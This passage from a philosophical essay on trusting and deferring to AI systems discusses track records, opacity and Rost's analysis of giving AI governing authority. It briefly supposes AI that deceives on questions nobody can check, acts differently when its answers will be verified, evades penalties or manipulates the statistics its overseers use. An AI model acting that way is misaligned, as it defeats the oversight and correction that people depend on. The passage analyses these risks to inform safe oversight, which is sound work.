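However, people have to find out whether the answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss tricky questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. Some assistants argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to trust the reliable assistants 67% of the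 time and the unreliable ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable ones 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. Four short conversations give people little to learn from, but more of them would probably not help people who never find out the answers.

### From questions we can check to questions we can't

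Suppose a machine has answered 10,000 questions that people later checked, and 99% of its answers were right. Someone now asks it the earlier question about whether a new law will have improved people's lives in three hundred years. The argument for trusting its answer is:

1. The machine is nearly always right about questions we can check.
2. This question is like those questions in whatever way makes the machine right about them.
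3. Therefore, the machine is probably right about this question too.

The machine's record on the 10,000 questions we checked doesn't establish that the questions we can't check are similar. If the 10,000 were a random sample of all questions, we could use the record to estimate how reliable the machine is on the rest. But the sample could include only questions we can check, and testing the machine on the others would require answers we don't have.

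More successes on checkable questions add little to our confidence in the machine's answer to a question we cannot check. Suppose the new question has a yes-or-no answer, and we think there is a 60% chance that it is like the checkable ones. If it is, the machine will be right 99% of the time, and if it isn't, the machine will do no better than a coin toss. Our confidence in its answer should then be about 79%. A perfect record on the checkable questions would raise that only to 80%.

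There are reasons to doubt the likeness. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites a classic study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is valid when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with feedback. The machine, like everyone else, gets no feedback on questions that can't be checked. So the lack of answers that prevents us from marking its work may also have prevented it from learning to do the work well. Its developers can't reward it for being right about such questions, only for giving answers that seem right to them.

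One reply is that we take the same step with people. If newly discovered documents keep proving a historian right, we trust her more about events for which no documents will ever turn up. Rejecting all such reasoning would mean giving up many reasonable beliefs. This is a fair point, but skill at one task is weaker evidence of skill at another in a machine than in a person, so the same record supports less trust in a machine.

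People can partly test whether a machine's accuracy on near-term questions is a guide to its accuracy on distant ones. They can ask it questions whose answers will come out at different times and see whether its accuracy falls as the questions reach further ahead. If it is right on 95% of questions that take a year to resolve and 94% of those that take ten years, there is some reason to trust its answers about twenty years ahead. If it does no better than guessing at five years, there is no reason to trust its answers about three hundred years ahead. These tests leave out questions that will never have an observable answer, and they could mislead if the machine can distinguish the answers people will eventually check from the rest.

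People can also justify deferring to a reasoner by how it produces its answers. We trust astronomers when they predict an eclipse over an empty stretch of ocean because the laws of motion are the same whether or not anyone is there to watch. This is probably the best reason to rely on a forecaster's track record in cases nobody can check, but it requires some understanding of how the forecaster works.

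Finally, deferring only requires the machine to be more likely to be right than we are. Humans have no track record on three-hundred-year questions either, so if a decision can't wait, the machine's advice may still be the best available. That assumes its errors are unintentional. A machine trying to mislead us could be wrong more often than chance, and it would be least likely to be caught on questions that nobody can check. People could also rely less on its answer by choosing a law that is easy to repeal.

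### How much to defer

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that people should normally defer to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, but should withhold or reconsider their trust in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
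- The user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Under a strict reading of the rule about domains, we could not trust a machine on any question that nobody can check. A looser reading would let the domain include questions similar enough to the validated ones, but then we would again have to judge what counts as similar enough.

Lange thinks a machine's answer should count as a strong reason alongside the user's own reasons. Preemptionists think the answer should replace those reasons, because mixing a worse judgement into a better one usually makes the better one worse. Suppose a machine is right about 99% of yes-or-no questions and a doctor is right about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the machine will be right about 98% of the time, so a doctor who overrules it on a hunch will usually be wrong. But if she knows that a nurse put the wrong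 patient's name on the scan, she should overrule the machine however good its record is. Lange's approach allows for this, and he thinks it would also help experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for such reasons. He expects few current AI systems to earn this kind of trust easily.

### Reliable but opaque

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know all the elements that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if, given her nature, she couldn't know them all. A sealed clock may be opaque to someone, but not essentially so if she could open it and learn how it works. A large computer simulation is essentially opaque to humans because none of us can examine and justify every step. Humphreys thought that many fields of science already had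 "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", and he used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how humans can evaluate methods that exceed their abilities.

His definition treats someone who has missed one step in a billion the same as someone who knows none of them. For Beisbart, a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. So a weather simulation based on known physics is probably less opaque than a neural network that learned to forecast from old records. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), Alvarado argues that some opacity doesn't come from the observer's limits at all. If so, even a more intelligent observer might be unable to remove it.

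Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn something from a process they can't inspect. Lange cites Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who argue that trust in medical AI depends on reliable results and doesn't necessarily require transparency. Our own minds offer some support for this view. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many of our brain processes are inaccessible to us, even though we can track their inputs and outputs. For example, people can't inspect how their brains recognise a friend's face, but we would still say they know who the friend is.

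*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* sets a slightly stricter condition, that people sufficiently understand what a technology does and what it can't do. Most people couldn't explain how a calculator finds a square root, but they know what it is for and that it can't give medical advice. The condition is harder to meet with a machine that will answer any question.

Hardwig considered two ways to describe knowledge that depends on other people. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community knows it. The 99 physicists had all the evidence between them. If no human can follow a machine's reasoning, no human community has the evidence, so we can say the community knows the conclusion only if we count the machine as a member.

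Hardwig also held that an expert's word isn't itself evidence for what she says. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects that claim but accepts that experts depend heavily on one another. Goldman's calculations also treat an expert's belief as evidence. For someone deciding whether to take a medicine, it makes little difference whether her well-founded belief that it will work counts as knowledge. Insight matters more when she wants to know whether it will also work for a kind of patient nobody has tested it on.

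### Giving the machine authority

Even if a machine's advice deserves trust, that doesn't give it the right to issue orders. In the preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether people could acceptably give a superintelligent system a limited role in government, such as checking compliance with a treaty. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job and that humans have the legal power to dissolve the role. His main claim is that theories of government assume the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds.

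| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A justification for its power that citizens can assess | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | People can see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties | Fails, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
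| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't do the job | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Institutional resilience | Government can keep working if the system fails | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost's account of accountability starts with central banks. A bank may keep its reasoning secret, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and eventually replace her. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. He argues that when a system is far more capable than its overseers, all the checks weaken together, because they rely on the overseers' ability to evaluate its performance. The overseers may be unable to judge its explanations or tell which outcomes it caused, so they won't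 know when to penalise it. It may also be able to evade the penalties.

Rost classes this as a problem that better tools for inspecting AI systems might solve, but he concedes that the checks may fail together for a more fundamental reason. He distinguishes opacity, where people can't see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they can see it but can't follow it. His concession seems right, because inspection tools would help with opacity but not help overseers understand the reasoning they could now see.

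Giving a system authority also makes its track record weaker evidence. An astronomer's prediction doesn't affect when an eclipse happens, but a system that manages an economy changes the outcome it is judged by, and nobody can observe how the economy would have done without it. Rost adds that a far more capable system could anticipate and influence the statistics its overseers rely on.

He suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. For example, a city could let a machine control the traffic lights in half its districts, chosen at random, and compare journey times and accidents with those in the other half. Nobody could run such a comparison for a treaty that covers the whole world.
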